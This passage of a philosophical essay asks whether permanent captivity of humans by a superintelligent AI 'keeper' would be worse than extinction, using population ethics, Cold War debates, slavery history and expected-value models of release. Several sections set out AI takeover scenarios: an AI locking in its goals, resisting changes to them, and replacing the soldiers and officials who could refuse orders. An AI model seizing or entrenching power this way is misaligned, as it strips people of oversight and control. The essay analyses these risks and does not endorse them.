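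The main objection to suffering-focused views is that they seem to imply that extinction would be better than even very good futures. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised it in 1955 against his own theory, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, describes a world that has become a paradise, but where somebody will suffer, perhaps mildly and briefly, if it continues. Negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone in this world painlessly. Parfit argued that if a theory makes the destruction of all life the best outcome, and we firmly believe it would be very bad, we should reject the theory even if nobody could bring that outcome about.

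Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has the same problem, since it would require killing everyone in a perfect paradise if slightly happier beings would replace them. He concludes that the prospect of killing everyone is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism. That is a fair point about killing, but the difficulty here remains, because the captives could die out of old age without being replaced. If the inhabitants of a paradise died out the same way, a traditional utilitarian would think it a great loss, while a negative utilitarian would be relieved.

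Suffering-focused views don't all have to go that far. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, revises negative utilitarianism to count frustrated needs, partly to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Mogensen notes that suffering might become impossible to compensate for only at an extreme that we can't be sure anyone will ever reach. He adds that ranking outcomes doesn't settle what we should do, and that we may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on the ranking. Leighton and Veldran, who want AI policy to prioritize preventing suffering, list the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life among the risks of uncontrolled AI.

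Suffering-focused views differ on whether captivity is worse than extinction. Strict negative utilitarianism ranks case A below extinction, but it also ranks a free and happy world below extinction if somebody in it has a headache, so it gives no special reason to fear captivity. A view on which good things can compensate for any suffering except torture can accept case A and reject case B. On that view, whether a real zoo would be worse than extinction depends on whether the keeper would ever torture anyone in a million years of complete control.

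## What does extinction end besides the welfare of individuals?

In the population comparisons, extinction scored zero on the assumption that the end of humanity isn't bad in itself. Many philosophers reject that assumption. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. Extinction seems to be different because it leaves no survivors.

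Captivity would leave human survivors, but whether that helps depends on why survival matters. If captives keep whatever made human survival valuable, only extinction destroys it, and *E* falls below zero. If captivity destroys it too, its loss gives us no reason to prefer either future.

### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, like the difference between dying and being dead. In 2025 Torres applied this distinction to a superintelligence that kills everyone. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad because of everything that will never happen. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct is better than continuing to exist, although most of them, including Benatar, would condemn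 an AI that caused extinction by killing people.

In one of Torres's examples, a superintelligence uses good arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and the species dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist has no objection, since the AI killed and coerced nobody, but a further-loss theorist still considers the extinction a tragedy.

In the fair comparison, where both futures include the same killing, nearly everything in *E* concerns being extinct. An equivalence theorist would put *E* close to zero, counting only the last ten thousand people's suffering from having no children and knowing they are the last. Torres holds a version of this view. On this view, the ranking depends almost entirely on how the later captives' lives go.

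A further-loss theorist would put *E* lower, but perhaps not by much. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because of how long civilisation might last and how much it might still achieve. People in a permanent zoo could not rebuild civilisation as survivors of the first war could, so much of what Parfit feared losing would be gone before the last captive died.

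Elizabeth Finneron-Burns doubts that such losses can make extinction wrong. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), she considers four reasons against it: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and traumatise them. She judges these reasons by contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, only the pain, deaths and trauma count, because neither a civilisation nor people who never exist can reject a principle. An AI that stopped its captives from having children might therefore wrong the captives, but not the children they would have had. If it let them have children, those children could object to how it treated them.

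Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in contractualism rules out claims by people who might exist. They rely on Parfit's suggestion that coming into existence can be good for someone even if it isn't better for her than never existing. They add that a possible person's claim needn't be equivalent to an existing person's claim to be helped. If they are right, extinction might wrong the captives who would have been born, but that seems plausible only for those whose lives would have been worth having.

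James Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal standpoint, it doesn't matter when humanity ends. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, finds this convincing. Captivity would only postpone extinction, even if the zoo ran for a million years.

One could reply to Lenman that individual people also die eventually, and an early death is still usually bad. But on the deprivation account, an early death is bad only because the lost years would have been good. If the same is true of a species, we can't say that losing the extra million years is bad until we know what they would contain.

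### Projects that need successors

Lenman thinks it is reasonable for people to care about the future of the species, but for personal reasons, since they want successors who will remember them and think about their work. In *The Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012) gives the best-known account of such reasons. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die.

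Scheffler expects most people to be deeply dismayed, even though the asteroid won't shorten their own lives. He also thinks few of them would decide whether the news was good by weighing all the joy the asteroid would end against all the torture. We want the things we value to last, and much of what we do depends on their lasting. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer would probably lose heart, because the cure may be decades away and its value lies in sparing many people over a long time. The same goes for much political campaigning and environmental protection, though Scheffler is less sure about art.

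The asteroid kills people's children and friends, which alone might explain the dismay. Scheffler therefore adds a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody dies early but humans have become infertile. He still expects people to lose interest in much of what they do. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes his conclusion that, in one specific sense, our own survival matters less to us than humanity's survival. Travis Timmerman replies that our lives needn't lose all their value just because nobody will come after us.

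Suppose the cancer researcher learns that after her death an AI will keep ten thousand people in a preserve, permanently. Her research is about as pointless as it was in the asteroid case, since the AI can presumably cure cancer without her. Someone campaigning for fair elections can no longer hope to succeed. But a novelist may still have readers if the AI stocks a library, and a family may still pass on its recipes and prayers. Captivity would preserve projects that need only an audience or heirs, but it would end most of those that need successors with the power to act.

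The captives would have projects of their own, and some of these would need successors too. A woman who teaches songs to children in the preserve has a reason to want more children. The chance to continue such projects is an advantage over extinction, but it can't justify captivity by itself. If every generation is miserable, creating a new one to give the previous one a sense of purpose only continues the misery.

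In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler says that our values give us reasons to want human generations to continue "under conditions conducive to human flourishing". In a note to the earlier lectures, he also finds it implausible that human existence is valuable enough to make every outcome containing it better than every outcome without it. His account therefore supports keeping a preserve where people can flourish, but gives little reason to keep a miserable one.

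### The value of humanity itself

For Scheffler, human survival matters because of what people already care about. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just for its usefulness to anyone. He contrasts this with the idea that we should keep humanity going to produce as many happy lives as possible. Similarly, a person who loves the Great Sphinx wants it to last but doesn't want more Sphinxes.

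Finneron-Burns says in *‘Humanity’* that a forest is a better comparison. People who value a forest needn't plant other forests, but they do have to replace the trees that die. They also have to decide how many trees make a forest, and the keeper of a small human zoo would face the same question about people.

The things Frick values in humanity include complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. Ordinary captives would have most of these capacities, so a zoo would seem to preserve much of humanity's final value. But Finneron-Burns quotes two passages in which Frick qualifies his view. In one, he says the goal is "not that humanity grimly soldiers on, but that it survives in a flourishing state". She concludes that he should accept that extinction wouldn't be bad if every human life were wretched.

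In the other passage, Frick imagines successive human generations that don't know any earlier generation existed. He thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost. A keeper could easily arrange this by raising each generation apart from its parents and hiding every record of the past. Tomas, who thinks the preserve is the whole inhabited world, is partly in this position. He knows his parents and their stories, but most of the history he belongs to is hidden from him.

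In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) make the stronger claim that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" because they are sentient, conscious and rational. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argues that a thing's importance depends on how much it contributes to the value of its surroundings. On this view, if nothing outside the Earth has value, then life on Earth matters on a cosmic scale, and human life probably matters most.

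Captives are as conscious as anyone else, so even a grim zoo would preserve what Lavazza and Vilaça value. But Kahane says pessimists can accept that life on Earth has intrinsic value while thinking that the value is negative. If the last minds in the universe were in torment, what happened to them would be extremely important and extremely bad.

Lavazza and Vilaça also think the value could continue outside human bodies. They propose that a humanity facing extinction should build humanoid robots that are at least sentient or rational to inherit its best qualities. They even suggest that a superintelligence that destroyed humanity could be a "super-successor", since humans had created and educated it. If so, part of what they value would survive human extinction, and a human zoo would preserve less that would otherwise be lost.

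Suppose instead that the value does depend on there being humans. In case B, where the keeper torments 5% of its captives, the sum of welfare was -750 million, so someone would have to value humanity's existence at more than 750 million to prefer case B to extinction. That is the welfare of about 11 million free lives at 70 each, which may not seem excessive for a whole species. But a zoo that lasts ten times as long contains ten times the misery, while the value of humanity's existence presumably doesn't grow tenfold. A long enough zoo of this kind would be worse than extinction unless no amount of suffering could outweigh that value. Finneron-Burns is unsure whether the value of humanity can outweigh the suffering of the people who make it up.

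### What a zoo would preserve

Finneron-Burns thinks humanity could be extinct while some people are still alive. By "humanity" she means human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. A catastrophe might leave one man and one woman who can feed themselves and reproduce but can't rebuild the population. A virus might destroy everyone's ability to reason. Or every human might live a wretched life. On her definition, humanity might be extinct even if an AI kept a million people alive.

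It seems a mistake to make flourishing part of the definition. If every person alive were enslaved in terrible conditions, it would be strange to say that humanity had already died out. One can say instead that humanity would survive but would have lost what made its survival worth wanting, an option that Finneron-Burns also considers. On this view, the zoo would preserve humanity, but there might be no good reason to preserve it.

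Conservationists already keep species in this condition. The ʻalalā, or Hawaiian crow, disappeared from the wild in 2002 but survived in breeding centres, where people chose the pairs. In 2017 Ann Tanimoto and colleagues compared recordings of captive crows with older recordings of wild ones and found that the captives had apparently stopped making the calls that wild crows used to defend their territory. People in a closed preserve might similarly remain healthy and fertile while losing any use for elections, trade or exploration. Conservationists usually hope to release the animals they breed, whereas the keepers of a human zoo might have no such aim.

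Recording a culture does not keep it alive. Tevfik Esenç, the last fluent speaker of Ubykh, a language from the Caucasus, died in Turkey in 1992. Linguists had recorded him, so we can still hear Ubykh, but no children grow up making jokes in it. If an AI killed everyone and kept a complete archive, all human culture would likewise be preserved only as a record, with no one left to continue it.

Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, lists the loss of valuable cultural artefacts among the possible reasons to prevent extinction. This is a weak reason to prefer captivity to extinction, because a careful machine could look after the Louvre without any humans. Captivity might also prevent people from creating new culture, for example if the keeper wanted a faithful re-enactment of the twentieth century and stopped its captives from writing new songs.

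However, captives have often added to their culture. Enslaved Africans on the coast of South Carolina and Georgia developed Gullah, a creole language that people still speak. The French composer Olivier Messiaen finished his *Quartet for the End of Time* in a German prisoner-of-war camp, and first performed it there with three other prisoners in January 1941. These examples show that captives can produce things their captors never planned. But the slaveholders and camp guards had less power to prevent this than an AI would, and Messiaen could hope to go home.

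Captives could still have reason to make music even if a superintelligence wrote better music, just as people still play chess although computers have been better at it for decades. Finneron-Burns makes a similar point, using a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams: whether humans or machines do these things can matter to us even if it might not matter to the universe. A zoo preserves much of what Frick values if the captives remember their past, argue about it and make something new. A breeding population without that freedom preserves much less, and could be worse than extinction if its members suffer.

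### One category for two outcomes

Researchers who study the gravest dangers to humanity usually put extinction and permanent subjection in the same category. In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. A permanent human zoo would normally count as such a dystopia.

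The category makes sense if the aim is to protect a very good future. Suppose such a future is worth a million, an empty world is worth zero, and a zoo is worth either 100 or -100. Either bad outcome loses roughly a million, and the difference between them is only 0.01% of that. Someone deciding how hard to work on preventing both can ignore the difference. But it is what matters to someone comparing the zoo with extinction, and the definition doesn't settle it, because it covers zoos worth 100, -100 or even -10 million.

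Bostrom and Ord use "humanity" to cover more than our species. Ord would include any new moral agents that humans give rise to. If the AI keepers were such agents and built a great civilisation, humanity in this broad sense might fulfil its potential while every member of *Homo sapiens* lived in captivity. Whether the outcome counted as an existential catastrophe would then depend mostly on the machines' achievements, which would be the same whether the humans were captive or extinct.

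In a paper on the badness of extinction, summarised by Queen's University, Owen Clifton raises a related problem with measuring the future by its total happiness. Many people think losing a utopian future would be terrible but losing a dystopian one would not, yet a large enough dystopia might contain more total happiness than the utopia.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith treats the claim that losing power to AI would be an existential catastrophe as a separate step in his argument. He gives it a probability of 95%, which leaves some room for a good future that humans no longer control. He asks whether losing control would cost the future most of its potential value, and even a firm yes wouldn't show whether that future would be better or worse than extinction.

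Surveys have also grouped extinction with permanent disempowerment. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. A researcher who expected everyone to die could have given the same answer as one who expected humans to live comfortably in captivity.

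## How much does a chance of later freedom count?

Captives might one day go free, whereas extinction is permanent, so someone who thinks captive lives are worse than nothing could still prefer captivity for the sake of the free people who might come afterwards. Whether that hope justifies the misery of captivity depends on how likely release is, how long it would take and how good life would be after it.

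People argued about a similar choice during the Cold War, under the slogans "better red than dead" and "better dead than red". Nuclear war might kill everyone, while giving in to the Soviet Union might put the whole world under a dictatorship. Much of the argument was about whether such a dictatorship would ever end.

### Russell and Hook

The best-known exchange was between Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and nuclear disarmament campaigner, and Sidney Hook, an anti-communist American philosopher, in the American magazine *The New Leader* in 1958. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 77838* (2004), an entry in the catalogue of Russell's papers, quotes a note in which Russell gave the subject of the exchange as "whether the extermination of mankind would be better or worse than a communist victory".

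In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell recalls that Hook thought Russian rule over the world would be so dreadful that human extinction would be better. Russell answered that nobody knows the future, which "may be immensely better than the past" as long as people survive. His example was the Mongol Empire, where he considered Genghis Khan's rule horrible and Kublai Khan's, only a generation later, admirable. Russell admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples on the other side, so historical examples couldn't settle the matter. He argued instead that any chance of a better world depends on hope. He conceded that this was "not a logical argument", but thought most people would find it convincing.

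Eleanor Roosevelt took a position similar to Hook's. In a passage reproduced in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, Russell describes his horror when she said in a BBC discussion that she would prefer the destruction of the human race to its succumbing to communism. A 1958 letter in The Spectator took the opposite view, answering a Mr Kristol, who had asked whether no world could ever be preferable to some worlds. The writer said no, and called it monstrous to abandon a million-year enterprise over a "relatively ephemeral political quarrel". That reply relies heavily on the quarrel being temporary, and would be harder to make about a tyranny that never ended.

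In an essay for *Partisan Review*, Hook (1962) gave reasons to think that a worldwide communist dictatorship might not end. He argued that resistance to Hitler had relied on countries that were still free or hostile to him, and that a communist world would have no such countries. He added that a communist dictatorship organises its own underground to help it destroy the real one. If it alone had nuclear weapons, it could also threaten to wipe out a town unless the town handed over its resistance fighters. Hook predicted that the people who had urged the West to disarm to save lives would then urge the fighters to give themselves up for the same reason.

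He didn't think the West faced a choice between war and surrender, because the balance of terror could hold until both sides disarmed. He also thought it dogmatic to predict that a nuclear war would kill everyone.

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, 33 years after the exchange, so Russell was right that this tyranny would end. But the Soviet Union never ruled the world, and its citizens could compare their lives with those of people in the West. Its fall is therefore weak evidence about whether a worldwide tyranny would end.

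### Jaspers on two kinds of loss

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers survived a dictatorship that outsiders brought down. The Nazis intended to send him and his wife to a concentration camp in 1945, but the American army reached Heidelberg first. In *The Future of Mankind*, he later compared the atomic bomb with totalitarian rule: "By one, we lose life; by the other, a life that is worth living" (quoted in TIME's review of the book, *Books*, 1961).

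That leaves open which of the two losses is worse, because a life that has stopped being worth living could be just below the neutral level or very far below it. Jaspers also denied that either loss was certain. According to TIME, he thought that one bomb wouldn't necessarily lead to all the others or kill everyone, and that people blackmailed into slavery might eventually recover their freedom by some roundabout route.

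Jaspers had been less hopeful just after the war. Printculture's *Spoken in 1945* reproduces a passage from *The Question of German Guilt* in which he imagines a dictator conquering the English-speaking countries from within. Nobody outside would then be left to liberate them, and despotism would return "with all means of technology". Jaspers accepted that people cannot be enslaved forever, but he called this a very distant comfort, like Plato's dictum that in infinite time everything possible will happen somewhere. Even if release is possible, the chance may be too small to justify the wait.

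### Warsaw and Pascal's wager

Philosophers returned to the question in the 1980s, when fear of nuclear war was high again. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), Anthony Kenny pointed out that the people of Warsaw were already living under the kind of rule the West would suffer if it surrendered. He asked whether anyone could believe that, even in the worst days of martial law, Poles wanted the West to end their agony by dropping a nuclear bomb on the city.

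Kenny's example suggests that life in Warsaw was worth living even if nothing changed, so it doesn't depend on hope. Things did change quickly, and by the end of 1989 the trade union movement Solidarity was leading Poland's government.

Kenny also considered a calculation in favour of keeping nuclear weapons. Suppose nuclear war is ten times as bad as communist domination, but deterrence carries only a 1% risk of war, while disarming makes domination virtually certain. The expected loss is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 from deterrence and about 1 from disarmament. Kenny preferred to reason as Pascal did in his wager about God, by comparing the worst outcome each policy could lead to. He thought nuclear devastation was so much worse than communist domination that we should avoid the policy that could lead to it, whatever the probabilities.

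Pascal's reasoning gives the opposite answer when the captor is an AI. Kenny could assume that domination was the milder of the two disasters because he could see what life was like in Warsaw. The worst captivity under an AI is torment that lasts as long as the machines do, and most people would find that worse than extinction. Comparing worst cases therefore favours extinction, however unlikely the torment is, which seems a good reason not to ignore probabilities here.

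McMahan's *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986) relied more directly on the chance of later freedom. He argued that if future people would have lives worth living, it matters more that they exist than that they avoid Soviet rule, especially since Soviet domination "could not be expected to last forever". He added that people who preferred death to Soviet rule could still choose it, whereas those who would rather live would have no choice in a nuclear war.

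All three of McMahan's points could fail in a human zoo. The captives' lives might not be worth living, their keeper might last indefinitely, and the keeper might prevent suicide.

### What a chance of release is worth

A simple model gives the chance of release needed for captivity to be better than extinction. Let *c* be the badness of a century of captivity, *r* the chance that the century ends in release, and *V* the value of the free future that would follow. Extinction has a value of zero. If captive lives are good on balance, *c* is negative and captivity is better than extinction even with no chance of release, so the calculation is needed only when *c* is positive.

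Each century of captivity then involves a loss of *c* and an expected gain of *rV*. If the chance of release never changes, the captives face the same prospects at the start of every century, so captivity is better than extinction exactly when *rV* is greater than *c*. With *c* = 1 and *V* = 100, captivity is better only if the chance of release is more than 1% per century.

The average wait for release is 1/*r* centuries, so the expected value of captivity is:

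*V* - *c*/*r*

| Chance of release per century | Average wait | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 centuries | +98 |
| 5% | 20 centuries | +80 |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 0 |
| 0.5% | 200 centuries | -100 |

Nazi Germany lasted 12 years and the Soviet Union about 70. If a regime like these has at least an even chance of falling within a century, *r* is at least 50%, and the good of a free future needs to be only a little greater than the harm of two centuries of tyranny. On those assumptions, Russell had the much stronger case.

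Captives might also die out before anyone releases them. If the chance of that is *d* per century, the expected value becomes:

(*rV* - *c*) / (*r* + *d*)

The chance of dying out appears only in the denominator, so it can't change whether the value is positive or negative. With a 5% chance of release, adding a 5% chance of dying out lowers the value from +80 to +40. With a 0.5% chance of release, adding the same chance of dying out raises the value from -100 to about -9. The value moves toward zero in both cases because dying out ends both the captives' misery and their hope of release, leaving them where extinction would have put them at the start.

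Someone who thinks the end of humanity is bad in itself can accept a smaller chance of release. If they count it as a loss of 100, release is worth 200 more than dying out, because it brings a free future worth 100 and avoids the loss. The chance of release then has to exceed only 0.5% per century. The chance of dying out in captivity still doesn't affect which future is better, because captives who die out have only postponed the loss.

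### Rule without successors or defectors

The economist Bryan Caplan doubted that past tyrannies are a good guide to future ones. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. In an extract in Econlib (2005), he asked whether such regimes have been short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's ended in military defeat, and Mao's became milder after his death, when Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. If these outcomes were accidental, later totalitarians could learn from them.

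Caplan thought that a regime's longevity depended mainly on succession. A dictatorship needs new leaders as committed as the old ones, but as long as free countries exist, its future leaders will see things abroad that weaken their commitment. A totalitarian world government wouldn't have that problem. In Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that one would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he acknowledged the guesswork involved. He also warned that people who wanted a world government to prevent global catastrophes might bring about a worse catastrophe.

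His figure is for human governments. A superintelligent keeper would not need successors, because software doesn't age. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years or longer. A human ruler's wishes become vague or contested after death, but the original digital mind could be run again to settle any dispute about what it meant. Its goals could also be stored in many places, with each copy used to correct errors in the others.

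Human regimes also depend on people who may refuse to obey. The Romanian army changed sides in December 1989, and Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament in August 1991. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that AI could remove this check by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They worried mainly about human leaders using loyal machines to seize power, but an AI ruling on its own behalf would need human helpers even less. AIs might still turn against one another, but a rebel AI would not necessarily free the humans.

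A keeper also would not need its captives. Solidarity began with a shipyard strike, and strikes work because employers need the labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for work and taxes, and that this pressure will weaken as machines take over the work. Captives who produced nothing could not bargain by withholding their labour, and those whose labour was useful would have some bargaining power only until machines replaced them.

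Hook's description of a world without free countries fits an AI keeper better than it fit the Soviet Union. The captives would have nowhere to escape to and no allies abroad, and any resistance movement might consist largely of the keeper's own agents.

### If the keeper might be permanent

These differences lower the chance of release, and may even mean there is none. Averaging the case where release is unlikely with the case where it is impossible gives the wrong answer.

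Suppose there is a 90% chance that the keeper can never be removed and will rule for 1,000 centuries, and a 10% chance that it resembles a human regime, with a 5% chance of release each century. With *c* = 1 and *V* = 100 as before, the second kind of captivity is worth 100 - 20 = 80 and the first is worth -1,000. The expected value is:

0.1 × 80 - 0.9 × 1,000 = -892

Even a fairly small risk that captivity is permanent can outweigh the hope of release. If the keeper is equally likely to be removable or permanent, the average chance of release in the first century is 2.5%. With that figure, the simple model gives a value of +60, which favours survival. But the true expected value is 0.5 × 80 - 0.5 × 1,000 = -460. The simple model assumes a modest chance of release in every possible future, when half of them offer none. With these numbers, survival is better than extinction only if the chance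 of permanence is below about 7.4%.

The result changes a great deal if the captives can't remove the keeper but are free to have no more children. They could then wait to see whether release comes, and let the population die out if it doesn't. Every century without release would make it more likely that the keeper was permanent. If they started with even odds that it was, waiting another century would no longer be worthwhile after about 27 centuries. A plan to give up at that point has an expected value of about +16 instead of -460.

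This is the strongest form of Russell's case, since captives can choose extinction later but can't undo it. It requires a keeper that would let its captives die out, and captives who would choose to. After 27 centuries of raising families, they might find it very hard to stop. And if there is a 90% chance from the start that captivity is permanent, the harm of even the first century outweighs its expected gain, which is only 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5.

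The value of freedom matters just as much. With a 90% chance that captivity is permanent, survival has a higher expected value than extinction if the value of a free future is more than 9,020 times the badness of a century of captivity. That ratio isn't absurd if free people might flourish for millions of years. But a keeper that can last for 1,000 centuries can perhaps last for a million, and the total misery would grow with the length of captivity.

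### If the keeper changes its mind

Captives who can't overthrow a keeper might still hope that it will let them go. People with complete power over others have occasionally freed them. In 1791 Robert Carter III, one of the richest planters in Virginia, began freeing more than 450 slaves after a religious conversion. Nobody forced him to, and he could have gone on benefiting from their labor. But most other planters, including many who said slavery was wrong, kept their slaves.

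It is hard to say whether a superintelligence would be more open to persuasion than a planter. It could certainly understand every argument for releasing its captives, but it might not care about the conclusion. An AI with settled goals also has a reason to protect them. If it wants to keep humans in a zoo, it can foresee that a later version of itself with different goals might close the zoo, so it would try to keep its goals from changing.

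A keeper could also let its captives go without changing its goals. One that held humans for study might finish the study, and one that confined them because they were dangerous might decide they no longer were. A keeper whose designers had left it uncertain about what was valuable might conclude that captivity was a mistake. These possibilities make it unreasonable to put the chance of release at exactly zero.

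However, an AI that lost interest in keeping humans captive might not free them. It might let them die as its industry expanded. Suppose there is a 5% chance per century that a keeper loses interest, and it frees its captives in only one out of ten such cases. The chance of release is then 0.5% per century, half of what it needs to be when *c* = 1 and *V* = 100. The keeper would have to free them in more than one out of five cases.

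The captives' freedom might also be worth less than they hoped. Generations of confinement could leave them without the skills or the desire to govern themselves, and the keeper might have used up most of the resources they would need. If the keeper released them, they would still be living next to a superintelligence that could confine them again at any time, so republican philosophers such as Pettit would say that they weren't free. They might have good lives anyway. But the future that justified the wait was presumably one in which humanity ran its own affairs, and that would require the keeper to give up its power as well as release them.

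## Who may judge that extinction would be better, and what do people say?

Even if captivity would be worse than extinction, it doesn't follow that anyone may end humanity to prevent it. In case B, the zookeeper torments about 5,000 of the 100,000 people alive at any time, and the other 95,000 have lives slightly better than nothing. Suppose a captive engineer finds a way to destroy the zoo and kill everyone in it painlessly. On the total view, an empty world would be better, and a strict utilitarian would tell her to go ahead. Most other people would object that she was about to kill 95,000 innocent people who wanted to live.

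A vote wouldn't solve the problem. A captive can give up her own claim to go on living, but not her neighbour's, and if 99% voted for extinction, the remaining 1,000 would still die against their will. The victims have a claim too, since they never agreed to suffer so that everyone else could live. Some philosophers who believe in rights think that rights can be overridden when enough is at stake. The engineer would have a much stronger argument for extinction if the keeper tormented nearly everyone and stopped them from dying. In case B, she should first look for something less drastic, such as sabotaging the experiments.

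### Having no children

A captive population can die out without anyone being killed, if the captives stop having children. A woman who decides against children leaves her neighbours free to choose differently, so she can't end the population alone. If 9,000 of 10,000 captives refused, but the other 1,000 and all their descendants had three children per couple, the sixth generation would number more than 11,000.

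Slaveholders in the American South relied on births, because the child of an enslaved mother was enslaved too. Age of Revolutions' *Enslaved Women and Maternal Resistance* (2022) argues that enslaved women understood this, so a woman who prevented or ended a pregnancy was refusing work that her owner considered necessary. Some women also did so because they didn't want their children to grow up in slavery, according to *Reproductive Labor and Resistance of Enslaved Women in the Antebellum South*, a Dartmouth course exhibit.

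One of them, Mary Gaffney, told an interviewer in the 1930s that she had "cheated" her master by having no children while she was a slave. She probably refused because she didn't want to bring children into slavery, and not just because she hated the man her master had forced her to marry, since she stayed with him after emancipation and they had five children.

Nobody knows how many women did the same, because they had to hide it. The enslaved population of the United States grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860, mostly through births, but this doesn't show that parents thought their children's lives would be worth starting. Djelid's (2022) doctoral thesis on forced reproduction describes slaveholders arranging marriages and forcing enslaved men to rape enslaved women. Likewise, if a keeper controlled births, a growing population wouldn't show that the captives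 wanted it to grow.

Margaret Garner went further than refusing to have children. In January 1856, aged 21, she escaped from Kentucky to the free state of Ohio with her husband Robert, their four children and his parents. According to the Kentucky Commission on Human Rights' *Margaret Garner*, her owner had forced her into a relationship, and people said he was probably the father of at least two of her children. When slave catchers surrounded the family's hiding place, she killed her two-year-old daughter and tried to kill the others so that they wouldn't have to go back. A federal commissioner returned the family to slavery, and Garner died of typhoid in 1858. Her husband later said she had told him never to marry again in slavery, but to live in hope of freedom.

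Garner had lived in slavery all her life, so she knew what she was judging far better than any philosopher. Yet she had to decide in a moment of terror, for a child too young to have a say. Her choice was also very rare. *Enslaved Women's Sexual Health*, published by AAIHS, a society of historians of Black thought, calls the killing of newborns by enslaved women "highly unusual". The historian Michael P. Johnson argued in 1981 that many of the infant deaths slaveholders blamed on mothers were probably cases of sudden infant death syndrome. Most enslaved parents raised the children they had. After the Civil War, many placed newspaper advertisements looking for sons and daughters whom slaveholders had sold decades earlier.

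### Creating someone who can't agree to it

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin offers an argument against breeding captives that doesn't depend on their lives being worse than nothing. In "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999), she imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island. They are already comfortably off, and he can't ask them first. He flies over and drops cubes of gold, each worth $5 million. One cube breaks a man's arm. The injured man may be glad overall to be rich, but Shiffrin thinks the donor still wronged him and owes him an apology and compensation.

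Shiffrin contrasts this with a rescuer who breaks an unconscious man's arm while saving his life. The rescuer does nothing wrong, because he inflicts a small harm to prevent a greater one. The donor inflicts harm only to provide a benefit that nobody needed, which Shiffrin thinks usually requires consent. Creating a child is more like dropping the gold. The child wasn't in danger before she existed, so creating her doesn't rescue her, but it exposes her to pain, grief and eventually death. She can't consent beforehand, and she can't easily get out of it later.

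Every part of Shiffrin's argument counts against a keeper that breeds humans for display, though she doesn't conclude that having children is always wrong. The keeper imposes confinement as well as the ordinary burdens of life, does so mostly for its own purposes, and may block the only way out. On her view, a captive with a life worth 20 could still have a serious complaint about having been created.

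One reply is that parents often impose risks on children to benefit them. Parents teach children to ski, for example, although a child could live well without skiing and might break a leg. Shiffrin could answer that childhood is an exception, because somebody has to decide for children until they can decide for themselves. Another reply is that consent protects people from having their wishes overridden, and nobody has wishes before conception. This reply is weaker as a defense of a keeper. If a keeper plants a bomb that will injure a child not yet conceived, it can't defend itself by saying that she had no wishes at the time.

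Rivka Weinberg takes a middle position in *The Risk of a Lifetime* (2016). She argues that having a child imposes a risk on the child, and that this is permissible if the parents meet two conditions. They must want to love and raise the child, and it wouldn't be irrational for them to accept the same risk as a condition of their own birth. A keeper that breeds people because it wants specimens fails the first condition. Captive parents could meet both if life in the preserve were tolerable enough. The keeper's breeding programme could then be wrong even though the couples living under it did nothing wrong by having children.

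Like Harman's account of harm, these arguments support a complaint against the keeper without ranking captivity below extinction.

### A right to leave

A captive future would be much easier to defend if people had the rights to leave, to refuse children and to decline further life. The first two rights could change how lives go without anybody dying. Suppose the victims in case B could leave the experiments as soon as they understood what was happening, and that this raised their welfare from -50 to -5. On the total view, the zoo's score would rise from -0.75 billion to about +2.06 billion, making it better than extinction.

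The right to leave would change the zoo's score less under other theories. With a critical level of 3, the zoo would still score about -1.69 billion, because most of its inhabitants would still have lives below that level. If only miserable lives count, it would score about -0.31 billion, which is far better than without the right to leave but still worse than an empty world.

If captives had these rights, their choices would also be better evidence about their lives than their survival under guard, as long as they knew what was outside and had somewhere to go.

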